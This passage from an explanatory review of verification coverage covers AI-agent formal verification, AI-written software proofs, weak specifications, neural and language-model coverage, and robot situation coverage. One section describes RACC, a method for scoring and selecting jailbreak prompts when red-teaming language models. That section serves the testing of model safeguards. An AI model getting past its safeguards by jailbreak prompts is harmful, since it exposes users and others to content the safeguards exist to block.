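Chip designers often must reach a coverage target before approving a design. Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification*, tested whether AI agents could close the remaining gaps in coverage. One of their measures is line coverage, which they define as the share of a design's statements that a tool has proved reachable and that the properties exercise. Suppose a circuit copies input d1 to output c if signals a and b are both on, and copies d2 otherwise. The property "always, if a and b then next c equals the current d1" exercises only the first branch, so line coverage is 50 percent.

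By their definition, the tool can also count a statement as covered once it finds a single execution that demonstrates it. This is a weaker standard than mutation-based coverage, which requires the properties to fail when the behaviour changes. The tool still catches some vacuous passes. For example, if a and b can never be on together in the environment model, the first branch stays uncovered.

In the workflow, a formal verification tool first lists the uncovered parts of the design. One agent extracts the relevant code and its timing, and another writes new properties for it. The tool then runs again, and the loop repeats. The researchers tested it on five designs with three language models. These are the results for GPT-5, before and after they added the coverage agents:

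| Design | Number of properties | Share proved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | 23 → 35 | 95.65% → 80% | 70.30% → 92.11% |
| CIC decimator | 28 → 33 | 53.57% → 78.78% | 71.54% → 81.04% |
| AXI4-Lite | 38 → 80 | 55.26% → 42.45% | 45.85% → 53.59% |
| Automotive design | 35 → 89 | 62.22% → 51.68% | 72.67% → 79.05% |
| Memory scheduler | 22 → 103 | 45.45% → 90.29% | 46.39% → 67.91% |

Coverage rose in all 15 combinations of design and model, but never above 92.11 percent. The share of properties that the tool could prove fell in six of the 15. A lower share doesn't necessarily mean the agents did harm. On the ECC design, for example, GPT-5's share fell from 95.65 to 80 percent, but the number of proved properties rose from 22 to 28. An unproved property might be wrong or too hard for the tool, or it might have exposed a bug in the design.

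A more serious concern is that the agents write the new properties from the uncovered code, together with context from the specification. One published example requires c to equal the previous value of a + b. If an agent takes such a property from a line of code that adds a and b, the tool will prove it and coverage will rise, even if the designer should have subtracted. Pothireddypalli and colleagues use an expert agent to check the intent of the properties, and humans supervise the workflow. But they measure performance only by coverage and the share of properties proved, so the comparison does not show how many design errors the extra properties caught.

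### Software proofs on a large scale

AI systems can now write proofs about real software that would once have been too expensive to attempt. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes proofs that its model Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

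Writing a separate specification for each library would have taken a lot of work, so the researchers used the existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed arbitrary data to part of a library. The researchers automatically turned each test into a formal requirement, and Claude then proved that the compiled program met it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the program must exit normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

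The proofs are about machine instructions for RISC-V processors, so a compiler mistake cannot invalidate them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of a block of memory.

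These are strong guarantees about a narrow requirement. They apply to 239 entry points in a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment, and do not extend to library functions that those entry points never call. The same library compiled for an Intel or Arm processor has different instructions and would need another proof. Like the bolted robot, a library that returned an empty result for every input would pass, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the result. A guarantee against memory errors is still valuable to most of the libraries' users, because attackers often exploit such errors.

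Claude also proved a much stronger requirement. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to the format's published standard, RFC 1950. Code that always returned an empty result would fail that requirement.

In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. These are demanding requirements on the messages and keys, and a program that merely avoids crashing would not satisfy them. Kohli and Chaudhuri report over three million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million.

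The proof still covers less than the headline suggests. EconoTimes reports that it covers a small program built to exercise one-to-one sessions and messaging, not all of libsignal, the library the app relies on. The theorem doesn't rule out flaws elsewhere in the library or in the app around it.

### Testing the strength of AI-written specifications

Anthropic's researchers took their requirements from existing tests. In many other systems, a language model writes the specification as well as the program and the proof, which makes a weak specification more likely. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measures how often specifications are weak in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny programmers write postconditions, which specify what must be true of a function's result.

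The researchers rebuilt an existing system for generating verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it on three sets of simple programming problems. They then checked whether each accepted program had a postcondition and, if so, whether it referred to anything defined in the separate specification file.

| Problem set | Programs the verifier accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition used the specification |
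|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, only about 31 of 1,625 accepted programs had a postcondition that used the specification, largely because the prompt's worked example had no postcondition and instead listed expected results for particular inputs. Dafny assumes that such expectations are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The verifier therefore showed that the programs were well formed and would finish, but most programs gave it no general requirement on the answer to prove.

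These figures show that the acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality, but they don't show that Claude can't write good specifications. The check is also crude, because it rejects a sensible postcondition written directly into the program and accepts one that refers to a named condition that is always true.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification and runs the program on the examples in the problem description. Even so, 11.48 percent of the verified programs in one set and 14.82 percent in another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although errors in the tests or in translating the program from Dafny to Rust could also contribute. In one illustration, the program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a non-negative result, so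 a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

One remedy is to run the postcondition on answers known to be right or wrong. A good postcondition accepts 7 for that list and rejects 0. This check, called Post2Exe in the VeriContest benchmark, resembles mutation-based coverage, but it changes the answer rather than the model. It cannot detect a weakness that the chosen answers don't expose.

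Specifications can also cover the wrong inputs. In *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written programs and proofs, one task accepts a list and a number k that may be as large as the number of distinct elements in the list. A language model wrote a condition requiring k to be strictly smaller. A program could then satisfy its specification and still fail when k equals the number of distinct elements, because the proof would not cover that case.

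A condition that no input satisfies makes the whole proof vacuous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of programs that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The test included a deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). One program declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The false claim therefore became provable, for the same reason that the stopping requirement holds in a model without people.

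Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a verification company, so they have a commercial interest in arguing that specifications need care. But they also cite measurements by other researchers. One agent's Lean statements compiled 89.5 percent of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5 percent of the time. In a study of specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Having a second model review the specification therefore helps but leaves many errors in place.

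AI-written models of existing software have similar problems. For one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to model how etcd, a distributed database, uses the Raft protocol to keep its copies consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Specifications that leading language models wrote for the benchmark scored almost 100 percent for syntax and about 46 percent for agreement with the real software. Coverage metrics cannot detect this kind of error, because they mutate the model and never run the software. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the original program on the same generated inputs and comparing their outputs. This catches some errors with little effort but does not prove that the two always agree.

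## Code coverage and neuron coverage as measures of testing

Coverage metrics for model checking measure how much of a model a specification constrains. Software testers use an older and simpler metric, code coverage, which measures how much of a program their tests run. Aviation authorities rely on it for flight software, and researchers have looked for an equivalent for neural networks since 2017.

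### Statements, branches and conditions

Suppose the stopping robot also makes deliveries. It should move only if its path is clear and either a user has called it or a delivery is due. The program first sets "move" to false, then sets it to true if "clear and (called or due)" is true.

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. Here a single test in which the path is clear and a user is calling runs every statement and scores 100 percent, although it never checks that the robot stays still when it should.

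Branch coverage is the share of a program's branches that the tests take. Full branch coverage needs a second test in which the whole condition is false, such as one with a blocked path. The two tests together take every branch, but neither involves a delivery.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough here:

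| Path clear | User called | Delivery due | Should move | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | A starting point for comparison |
| No | Yes | No | No | Blocking the path changes the outcome |
| Yes | No | No | No | Removing the call changes the outcome |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | With no call, a delivery changes the outcome |

Testing every combination would take eight tests. The difference grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC may need only 11 tests.

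The extra tests can catch mistakes that branch coverage misses. If the programmer types "not due" instead of "due", the first two tests still pass and the last two fail.

But coverage applies only to code that exists. If the programmer forgets deliveries, the condition becomes "clear and called". The first three tests then give full MC/DC, and the program passes all of them.

### What aviation rules require

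The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, guards against this problem by requiring engineers to derive their tests from the written requirements. A requirement about deliveries would lead to a test with a delivery due, even if the code contains nothing about deliveries. Engineers run these tests, then measure how much of the code the tests covered.

The coverage they need depends on how much harm a failure could do:

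| Worst effect of a failure | Coverage required |
|---|---|
| Major | Statement |
| Hazardous | Statement and decision |
| Catastrophic | Statement, decision and MC/DC |

Decision coverage is close to branch coverage and requires every yes-or-no decision to come out both ways.

Engineers have to explain any code that the tests leave uncovered. They may have missed a test, or the code may do something necessary that nobody wrote down as a requirement. It may be left over from an earlier version, in which case they remove it. If the code is deliberately inactive on a particular aircraft, they must show that it cannot run by accident. Coverage therefore mainly helps engineers find untested or unintended code, and a high score alone doesn't show that the software is correct.

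### Why code coverage fails for a neural network

The two-neuron network from the earlier sections computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A program for it needs only a few lines of arithmetic, and any input executes all of them. Even if the programmer writes ReLU as a branch, a single positive input covers both sides, because one neuron receives x and the other receives −x.

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a large neural network has been tested. The network's code mostly repeats multiplication, addition and an activation function, and it would be the same if every weight were random. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, so no particular line of code handles, for example, pedestrians in raincoats. Engineers therefore can't find untested behaviour by looking for uncovered lines, nor can they trace each weight to a requirement.

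The European Union Aviation Safety Agency described an alternative in a March 2024 concept paper. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that their data represent those conditions completely and accurately. Developers must keep test data separate from training data, estimate how well performance will carry over to new inputs, and check that small changes or adverse conditions don't disrupt the results. Ordinary software standards still apply to the program that runs the network. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later guidance.

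### Neuron coverage

The test system DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage in 2017. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepXplore's creators treated neurons like the statements of a program. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

In the two-neuron network, the input 0.5 gives outputs of 0.5 and 0, and the input −0.5 gives 0 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.25, these two tests together activate every neuron, so neuron coverage is 100 percent.

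Suppose the specification says that y is at most 0.9 for every x between −1 and 1. Both tests pass, because y is 0.5 each time, but the network violates the specification at x = 1, where y = 1. Raising the activation threshold to 0.75 doesn't solve the problem, because the inputs 0.8 and −0.8 together activate both neurons and still pass. Tests can therefore reach full neuron coverage and miss a violation, even in a network this small.

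Researchers have proposed many finer criteria. The table applies some of them to the two-neuron network, assuming that its training inputs ranged from −1 to 1.

| Criterion | What the tests have to cover | In the two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | k equal sections of each neuron's range in training | With k = 10, there are 20 sections |
| Neuron boundary coverage | Outputs below and above each neuron's training range | At most half, because ReLU is never negative |
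| Strong neuron activation coverage | Outputs above each neuron's training range | Inputs 1.2 and −1.2 cover both neurons |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer | With k = 1, inputs 0.5 and −0.5 cover both |
| Pairwise combinations | Every on-or-off combination of two neurons in a layer | Three of four, because both are never on together |

Covering all 20 sections would expose the false claim, because any output above 0.9 violates it. But if the claim were that y is at most 0.95, a test with an output of 0.92 would cover the top section and pass. Inputs outside the training range count toward the boundary criteria, but the claim doesn't apply to them.

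Other criteria are based on the connections between layers. One adapts MC/DC by looking for two inputs between which only one neuron in a layer changes sign and a neuron in the next layer also changes sign. Surprise coverage measures how much the neuron outputs for a test differ from those for the training data, divides that scale into intervals, and counts how many the tests reach.

Distribution-aware criteria do not use a threshold to count each neuron as on or off. The best known is NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It measures how much each neuron's outputs vary across the test suite and how strongly the outputs of neurons in the same layer vary together.

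### Using coverage to generate tests

Coverage can also guide the search for new tests. A program starts with ordinary inputs, called seeds, and makes small changes to them, such as adding noise to an image or replacing a word with a synonym. If a changed input raises coverage, the program keeps it and changes it again. The idea is that inputs which make the network behave in new ways are more likely to reveal errors.

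The program also needs a way to detect errors. It usually reports an error when a small change to the input alters the network's answer, on the assumption that the right answer should stay the same. This works only if the changed input still means the same thing, and Guo and colleagues note that many researchers check this by hand.

### Weak links to robustness and errors

Early work assumed that a network with higher test coverage was more likely to be robust. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this on 100 image classifiers in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks on handwritten digits or small photographs and attacked each with three methods that slightly alter an image to cause a wrong answer. They then retrained each network once per method with the altered images added to the training data, which produced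 the other 75.

One study calculated 25 measures, including eight kinds of coverage and two of robustness, and found only limited correlation between coverage and robustness. Improving coverage did not help make networks more robust. Developers usually improve a network by retraining it, rather than by changing faulty code as programmers do to fix a bug, and tests with higher coverage were not guaranteed to make better training data.

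Other researchers examined whether coverage helps find errors. Guo and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Li and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the rate of mistakes on natural inputs. High-coverage test suites had seemed effective mainly because their creators had filled them with inputs designed to fool the network. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage could make test inputs less natural and reduce the number of faults found.

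Testers with many unlabelled inputs often have to choose which ones to pay people to label. According to Guo and colleagues, coverage is often less effective for making this choice than methods based on the network's uncertainty or on surprise.

Much of this evidence comes from small image networks. Guo and colleagues surveyed 89 studies and found that 64 used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They also found no consensus on how to evaluate coverage criteria.

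### A newer criterion under review

Yuan and colleagues designed NLC to fix the faults of earlier coverage criteria, and in their experiments it outperformed those criteria. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC lacks properties that any coverage metric needs.

One requirement for a coverage metric is that adding tests should never lower the score. The variance of a neuron's output does not meet this requirement. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

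To keep the score from falling, Yuan and colleagues ignored any test that would lower it, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. With the tests 10, −10, 5 and −5, for example, the score stays at 100 if 10 and −10 come first, but ends at 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, because all four tests then count.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling standard test sets 20 times for each of three image networks. The gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 0.84 to 4.22 percent on the CIFAR-10 photographs and from 7.46 to 10.42 percent on the larger ImageNet set. These differences are modest, but they could change the ranking of two similar test suites.

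NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to measure what share of the testing is done. It adds up scores from every layer, but the last layer contributed more than 89 percent of the total in every case.

The experiments that favoured NLC started from an assumed ranking of test suites and checked whether the scores matched it. For example, Yuan and colleagues assumed that a standard test set should score higher than a set of slightly altered images on which the network's answers had not changed. Kim and colleagues compared two such sets on 101 deliberately faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network. The standard set exposed 44 and the altered set 46. This result casts doubt on the assumed ranking, though a difference of two is too small to show that the altered images are better.

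### Coverage of language models

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to transformers. It examined seven criteria, including neuron coverage and two versions of NLC, on language models with 12 million to 7 billion parameters.

To test whether coverage responds to errors or only to unfamiliar text, they started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. One contained misspellings and word changes that left the model's answer unchanged, and the other contained similar changes that made the answer wrong. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" had no effect, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" produced an error.

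The harmless and harmful changes raised coverage by almost the same amount. In encoder models such as BERT, for instance, strong neuron activation coverage rose by 19.4 percentage points with the harmless changes and by 20.1 with the harmful ones. Averaged over all the criteria, the harmful changes added only 0.32 percent more coverage than the harmless ones according to the abstract, or 0.28 percent according to one passage in the results. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of 33 comparisons, so coverage seems to respond to errors, but far too weakly to be much use for finding them.

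Some scores also had no room to rise. With a threshold of 0.25, the original inputs had already activated every neuron in BERT.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide test generation. From 1,000 seeds, they generated 10,000 altered inputs with each method and counted how many made a model give a wrong answer:

| Guidance | Inputs that caused an error |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
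| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three combined | 2,045 |

The combined method raised the share of errors by 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89 to 20.45 percent. The abstract reports the same gain, but the introduction gives 3.35 percent, which doesn't match any of the results. Neuron coverage alone found only 15 more errors than random changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

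The combined method found 29 percent more errors, but measuring coverage took about 265 seconds, and the experiment compared the methods on equal numbers of inputs rather than equal amounts of time. A random generator might have found just as many errors by using that time to try more inputs.

### Coverage as a measure of diversity

Coverage does better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original inputs with suites made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. They expected the original suite to score highest, then a large suite of altered copies, then a smaller one. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 configurations for classification tasks and in 18 of 22 for text generation. Most of the exceptions involved NLC or neuron coverage with a low threshold.

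They borrowed this test from Yuan and colleagues. Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption behind it, because altered copies that look alike to a person may produce quite different activity in a network. When they compared average patterns of neuron activity, noisy copies of 100 well-chosen photographs closely resembled a full CIFAR-10 test set. By another measure, 40 photographs could represent the whole set. Few testers would accept 40 photographs as a substitute for 10,000, so these results also show how much a claim about diversity depends on the measure used.

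Ren and colleagues' other diversity test is less open to this objection. They compared suites of inputs from one category, such as positive reviews, with suites of the same size containing inputs from two categories. They also included a smaller single-category suite, which they expected to score lowest. The scores followed the expected order in 30 of 33 configurations. If the inputs already have labels, a tester can count the categories instead of measuring coverage. Coverage could be more useful for choosing a varied sample from unlabelled data before paying people to label it.

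### Coverage of safety-related concepts

The results may be weak because most neurons have little to do with the errors a tester cares about. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes criteria that measure only safety-related activity. It focuses on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce harmful content it should refuse to give.

The method starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts from various categories. Wei and colleagues feed these to a model and record the activity in its middle layers. They then use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the 64 directions in which this activity varies most. Some of these directions have a recognisable meaning. For example, one responds most strongly to questions about making weapons.

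They score a test suite by measuring how far each prompt moves the model's activity along each direction. The simplest of their six criteria is the share of directions in which at least one prompt moves activity past a threshold. Others count the pairs of directions that are active together, or the groups of similar prompts that the suite reaches.

They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each on two sets of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. Starting from a basic suite, they added equal numbers of different kinds of prompts and compared the average change in RACC's six scores with the average change in five neuron-based scores:

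| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-based, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-based, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Reworded copies | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Harmless prompts, which are useless for this kind of test, show the clearest difference. They raised the neuron-based scores more than anything else did but barely affected RACC. In another experiment, half the candidate prompts were harmless or reworded copies. When testers used neuron-based coverage to choose half of the SorryBench candidates, only 25 percent of their choices were useful, worse than choosing at random. With RACC's three simplest criteria, 75 percent were useful.

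RACC's score also rose with the variety of prompts. In suites of 100 harmful prompts, increasing the number of risk categories from two to ten raised its average score by 52 percent, while the neuron-based average rose by only 1 percent.

The evidence that RACC favours successful jailbreaks is much weaker. For the model Vicuna on SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised the score by 7.63 percent and other harmful prompts by 7.62 percent. Wei and colleagues then varied the settings for this model on both sets of prompts. In 29 of 36 fixed settings in their tables, the jailbreaks added less coverage than the same number of other harmful prompts, although the researchers write that jailbreaks consistently added more.

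RACC helped to pick successful attacks from a pool in which 70 percent had failed. After trying half the pool, testers had found between 110 and 115 successful attacks on average using its three combined scores, compared with 89 using neuron-based coverage.

These results support using RACC to remove irrelevant prompts and increase variety, but its scores depend on which prompts its users choose for calibration. When the test prompts came from different risk categories than the calibration prompts, the average score fell by 25 percent. A tester who overlooks a category of harm in the calibration set may therefore get a high score without testing for that harm. RACC also needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies rarely give to outside testers, and Wei and colleagues tried it only on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

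## Coverage of situations, and what failure-free tests show

Code coverage and neuron coverage measure what happens inside a system. Testers can also list situations that might arise around it and count how many their tests include. This suits robots and vehicles, which often fail in circumstances for which nobody wrote any code. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) gives the example of a courier robot that leaves the road to avoid a pile-up, planning to stop on the grass. Snow covers the grass, and the robot slides towards a group of children. If its program distinguishes only dry, wet and icy weather, tests could run every line of code without including snow.

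### Coverage-driven verification

In coverage-driven verification, engineers use gaps in coverage to decide what to test next. Chip designers had used this method for more than a decade, on designs with billions of transistors, before Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues applied it to a robot in *Model-Based, Coverage-Driven Verification and Validation* (2015).

The system has four parts, connected to a simulator. A test generator writes a script of what the simulated person will do, including timings and sensor values. A driver plays the script in the simulator, where the robot's real control code responds to it. Each checker monitors one requirement and records whether the robot met it, broke it or never reached the point where it applied. A coverage collector counts the lines of code, requirements and combinations of events that the tests have reached. An engineer looks for gaps and adjusts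 the generator to fill them, and the cycle repeats.

The robot, BERT2, hands an object to a person. When the person tells it to start, it picks up the object and holds it out. Once the person signals that they are ready, the robot checks whether they are looking at the object, have a hand near it and are pulling on it. It should let go only if all three are true. The code has 212 statements, and the researchers wrote checkers for 11 requirements, including a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second for the robot's hand.

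The researchers compared three ways of generating tests. Random tests used randomly chosen actions for the person. Constrained tests were also random but always began with the person activating the robot. For the model-based tests, the researchers modelled the whole interaction and used the model checker Uppaal to find executions that illustrated four of the requirements. They then removed the robot's actions from each execution, leaving a script for the person.

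| Type of test | Number of tests | Requirements checked | Collisions with the person above the speed limit | Gripper closed too near a hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 9 of 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Constrained | 100 | 9 of 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Model-based | 4 | 11 of 11 | 1 | 0 |

The robot broke the speed limit in all 204 tests. It released the object only in the model-based tests, because the person first has to do several things in the right order. The most serious fault, a fast collision with the person, also appeared in those tests. But the robot closed its gripper too near the person's hand only in the random tests.

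The researchers also listed 20 possible combinations of human behaviour and robot response. A set of 100 random tests reached 7 of them, and 160 model-based tests reached 11. Another 180 model-based tests, with a shorter time limit for the robot's decision, reached 18. The other two combinations, in which the person never starts the robot or never signals that they are ready, came up only in the random tests.

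Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, made a similar comparison with a robot that hands over four table legs. They added a method in which belief-desire-intention agents play the person, the sensors and the robot, and the agents' choices become the test script. Each method produced 160 tests. The agent-based tests ran 92 percent of the code. The robot broke the rule against releasing a leg when the person isn't ready twice, both times in the agent-based tests. Random tests reached 11 of 14 groups of combinations, while both model-based methods reached all 14. But the random tests detected the gripper closing near a hand 31 times, compared with 2 and 4 times for the other methods.

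A likely reason is that a model of the interaction reflects its author's idea of how people behave. It can guide a test through a long sequence that would rarely occur by chance, but a person who reaches into the gripper at the wrong moment isn't following the sequence the author expected. In a second scenario, a home robot shared a flat with a small dog, and all three methods found faults. The methods reached similar combinations, partly because the robot fell over when it hit the dog and couldn't finish its tasks.

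The earlier study represented the person as a floating head and hand. It also assumed that the robot's sensors were perfect, so no amount of coverage in that simulator could have revealed a sensing fault.

### Listing the situations

Situation coverage is the share of listed external situations, or combinations of them, that the tests include. Unlike the combinations in the handover studies, these situations exclude the robot's own responses.

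Alexander and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at road junctions. A junction may have roads from any combination of north, south, east and west, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible junctions, counting dead ends. At each one the car may meet another car, a bicycle, a lorry or a pedestrian, which gives 15 × 4 = 60 situations. A weaker criterion would require each junction and each type of road user to appear at least once, leaving only 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover.

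A tester also has to decide when a situation counts as covered. A map may contain a crossroads and a lorry, but the car could finish its route without meeting the lorry there. Alexander and colleagues consider it more informative to count the situation only if the two meet there during the run.

Counting a situation as covered after one test assumes that the car would behave the same way, or at least fail the same way, in every version of it. Suppose the car's program doesn't allow for how far a long lorry's rear wheels swing out in a turn. This may cause a failure only if the two vehicles arrive from particular directions at particular speeds, so a test suite could cover all 60 situations and miss the fault.

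Scenario coverage, a related measure, counts scripted sequences of events. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, explain that a situation specifies only a starting state and the rules for what happens next. Other road users can therefore react to the car instead of following a script.

The operational design domain is an obvious source of situations, since it describes the conditions in which the system should work. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) starts from such a description for an inspection drone in a mine. The description included airflow, dust, methane, machinery and wall materials, and its categories could be combined in thousands of ways. The paper reduces it to five yes-or-no factors: whether the drone has to turn a corner, something blocks its path, it must fly near a wall, the mine is dark, and a person is present.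 This gives 2⁵ = 32 situations. In one test in the dark, the drone turned a corner and then hit a bar.

Proma and colleagues describe the possible situations as limitless. A score of 100 percent would therefore mean only that the drone had been through all 32 listed situations, which do not include dust or methane.

### Pairs of conditions

Suppose the stopping robot's makers list ten factors, such as lighting, floor surface, slope and load, and give each factor five values. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Testing them all at one minute each would take more than 18 years.

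Pairwise coverage needs far fewer tests because it only requires every value of each factor to appear at least once with every value of every other factor. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so the tests have to cover 1,125 value pairs. Since each test covers 45 of them, a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough.

Full pairwise coverage will expose a fault that always appears when two particular values occur together. But suppose the robot skids into people only when the floor is wet, the slope is steep and the load is heavy. With ten factors of five values each, there are 120 ways to choose three factors and 125 combinations of values for each choice, for a total of 15,000. Each test covers 120 of these, so 40 tests can cover at most 4,800, or 32 percent. A suite of 40 tests could therefore have full pairwise coverage and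 still miss at least 68 percent of the three-factor combinations, possibly including the one that makes the robot skid.

### Experiments with seeded faults

Researchers at the University of York have tested whether situation coverage helps find faults. They added known faults to simulated vehicles, a technique called seeding, and compared coverage-guided tests with random ones.

Hawkins and Alexander used a simple simulated car that had to reach a target on a road map without hitting anything or leaving its lane. They described each map by three distances, such as the distance from the start to the target, and divided each distance into six levels, which gave 6³ = 216 situations. Their guided method generated 20,000 random maps and ran only those that represented a new situation. The random method ran every map it generated until it had used as much computing time as the guided method.

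Over five repetitions, the guided tests covered an average of about 80 percent of the situations and the random tests 36 percent. Both methods found all seven seeded faults, with an average of 5.05 per guided map and 4.50 per random map. The guided maps also tended to have longer routes, which gave the car more time to fail. In a separate set of guided tests, differences in coverage accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

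Hawkins and Alexander suggest that the faults were too easy to find. The car's software was so immature that about a third of runs included an accident even without a seeded fault, so they had chosen the seven faults, from a set of 20, to be noticeable despite these accidents. A fifth of the random maps each revealed all seven, which made it hard for a better method to show an advantage. They expect situation coverage to be more useful for mature software, where the remaining faults may depend on unusual combinations of events.

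Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, used CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. Their car used a camera and a neural network to detect another vehicle at a T-junction and brake. There were 12 kinds of encounter and eight weather and road conditions with six levels each, giving about 20 million combinations. The guided method counted how often it had used each value of each factor and favoured the least used. Each method ran 100 tests per fault:

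| Seeded fault | Crashes, random tests | Crashes, guided tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Car needs too much certainty before it reacts | 69 | 58 |
| Car ignores vehicles away from the centre of the image | 54 | 51 |
| Car reacts only to vehicles that are very close | 40 | 37 |

Random testing produced more crashes with every fault, although differences of this size could be due to chance. Tahir and Alexander argue that guided testing still has an advantage because it spreads the tests more evenly. Random testing may cover one kind of encounter only once, and if that test ends in a crash, the crash rate for that kind is 100 percent. But even if the tests were spread equally, each kind of encounter would get only about eight, so the individual crash rates are still rough.

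Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, repeated the experiment with milder faults. Normally, the car reacted if its network was at least 70 percent sure it had seen a vehicle. Tahir and Alexander's fault had raised this threshold to 95 percent, and the new one raised it only to 80. Proma and Alexander expected guided testing to do better on these harder faults, but random testing did better again. With one fault, the guided tests produced fewer crashes than with no fault. The researchers suggest that the car's simple algorithm and single camera may explain this odd result.

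These experiments were small, and none of them used mature software. The two CARLA studies also counted crashes, which favours a method that often returns to the same dangerous junction, even though repeated crashes with the same cause teach a developer very little. Still, three attempts have failed to show that guided testing finds more faults than random testing. Proma and colleagues later seeded three faults in the mine drone, and each led to a safety violation in their tests, but they didn't compare their method with random testing.

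### Checking every arrangement within limits

A constraint solver can check far more situations than a simulator can run. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues used an SMT solver to check a drone's mission. They fixed the drone's behaviour but let the obstacle positions, no-fly zones and altitude limits vary within stated bounds. The solver then searched for any flight, in any permitted arrangement, that would break the mission's requirements.

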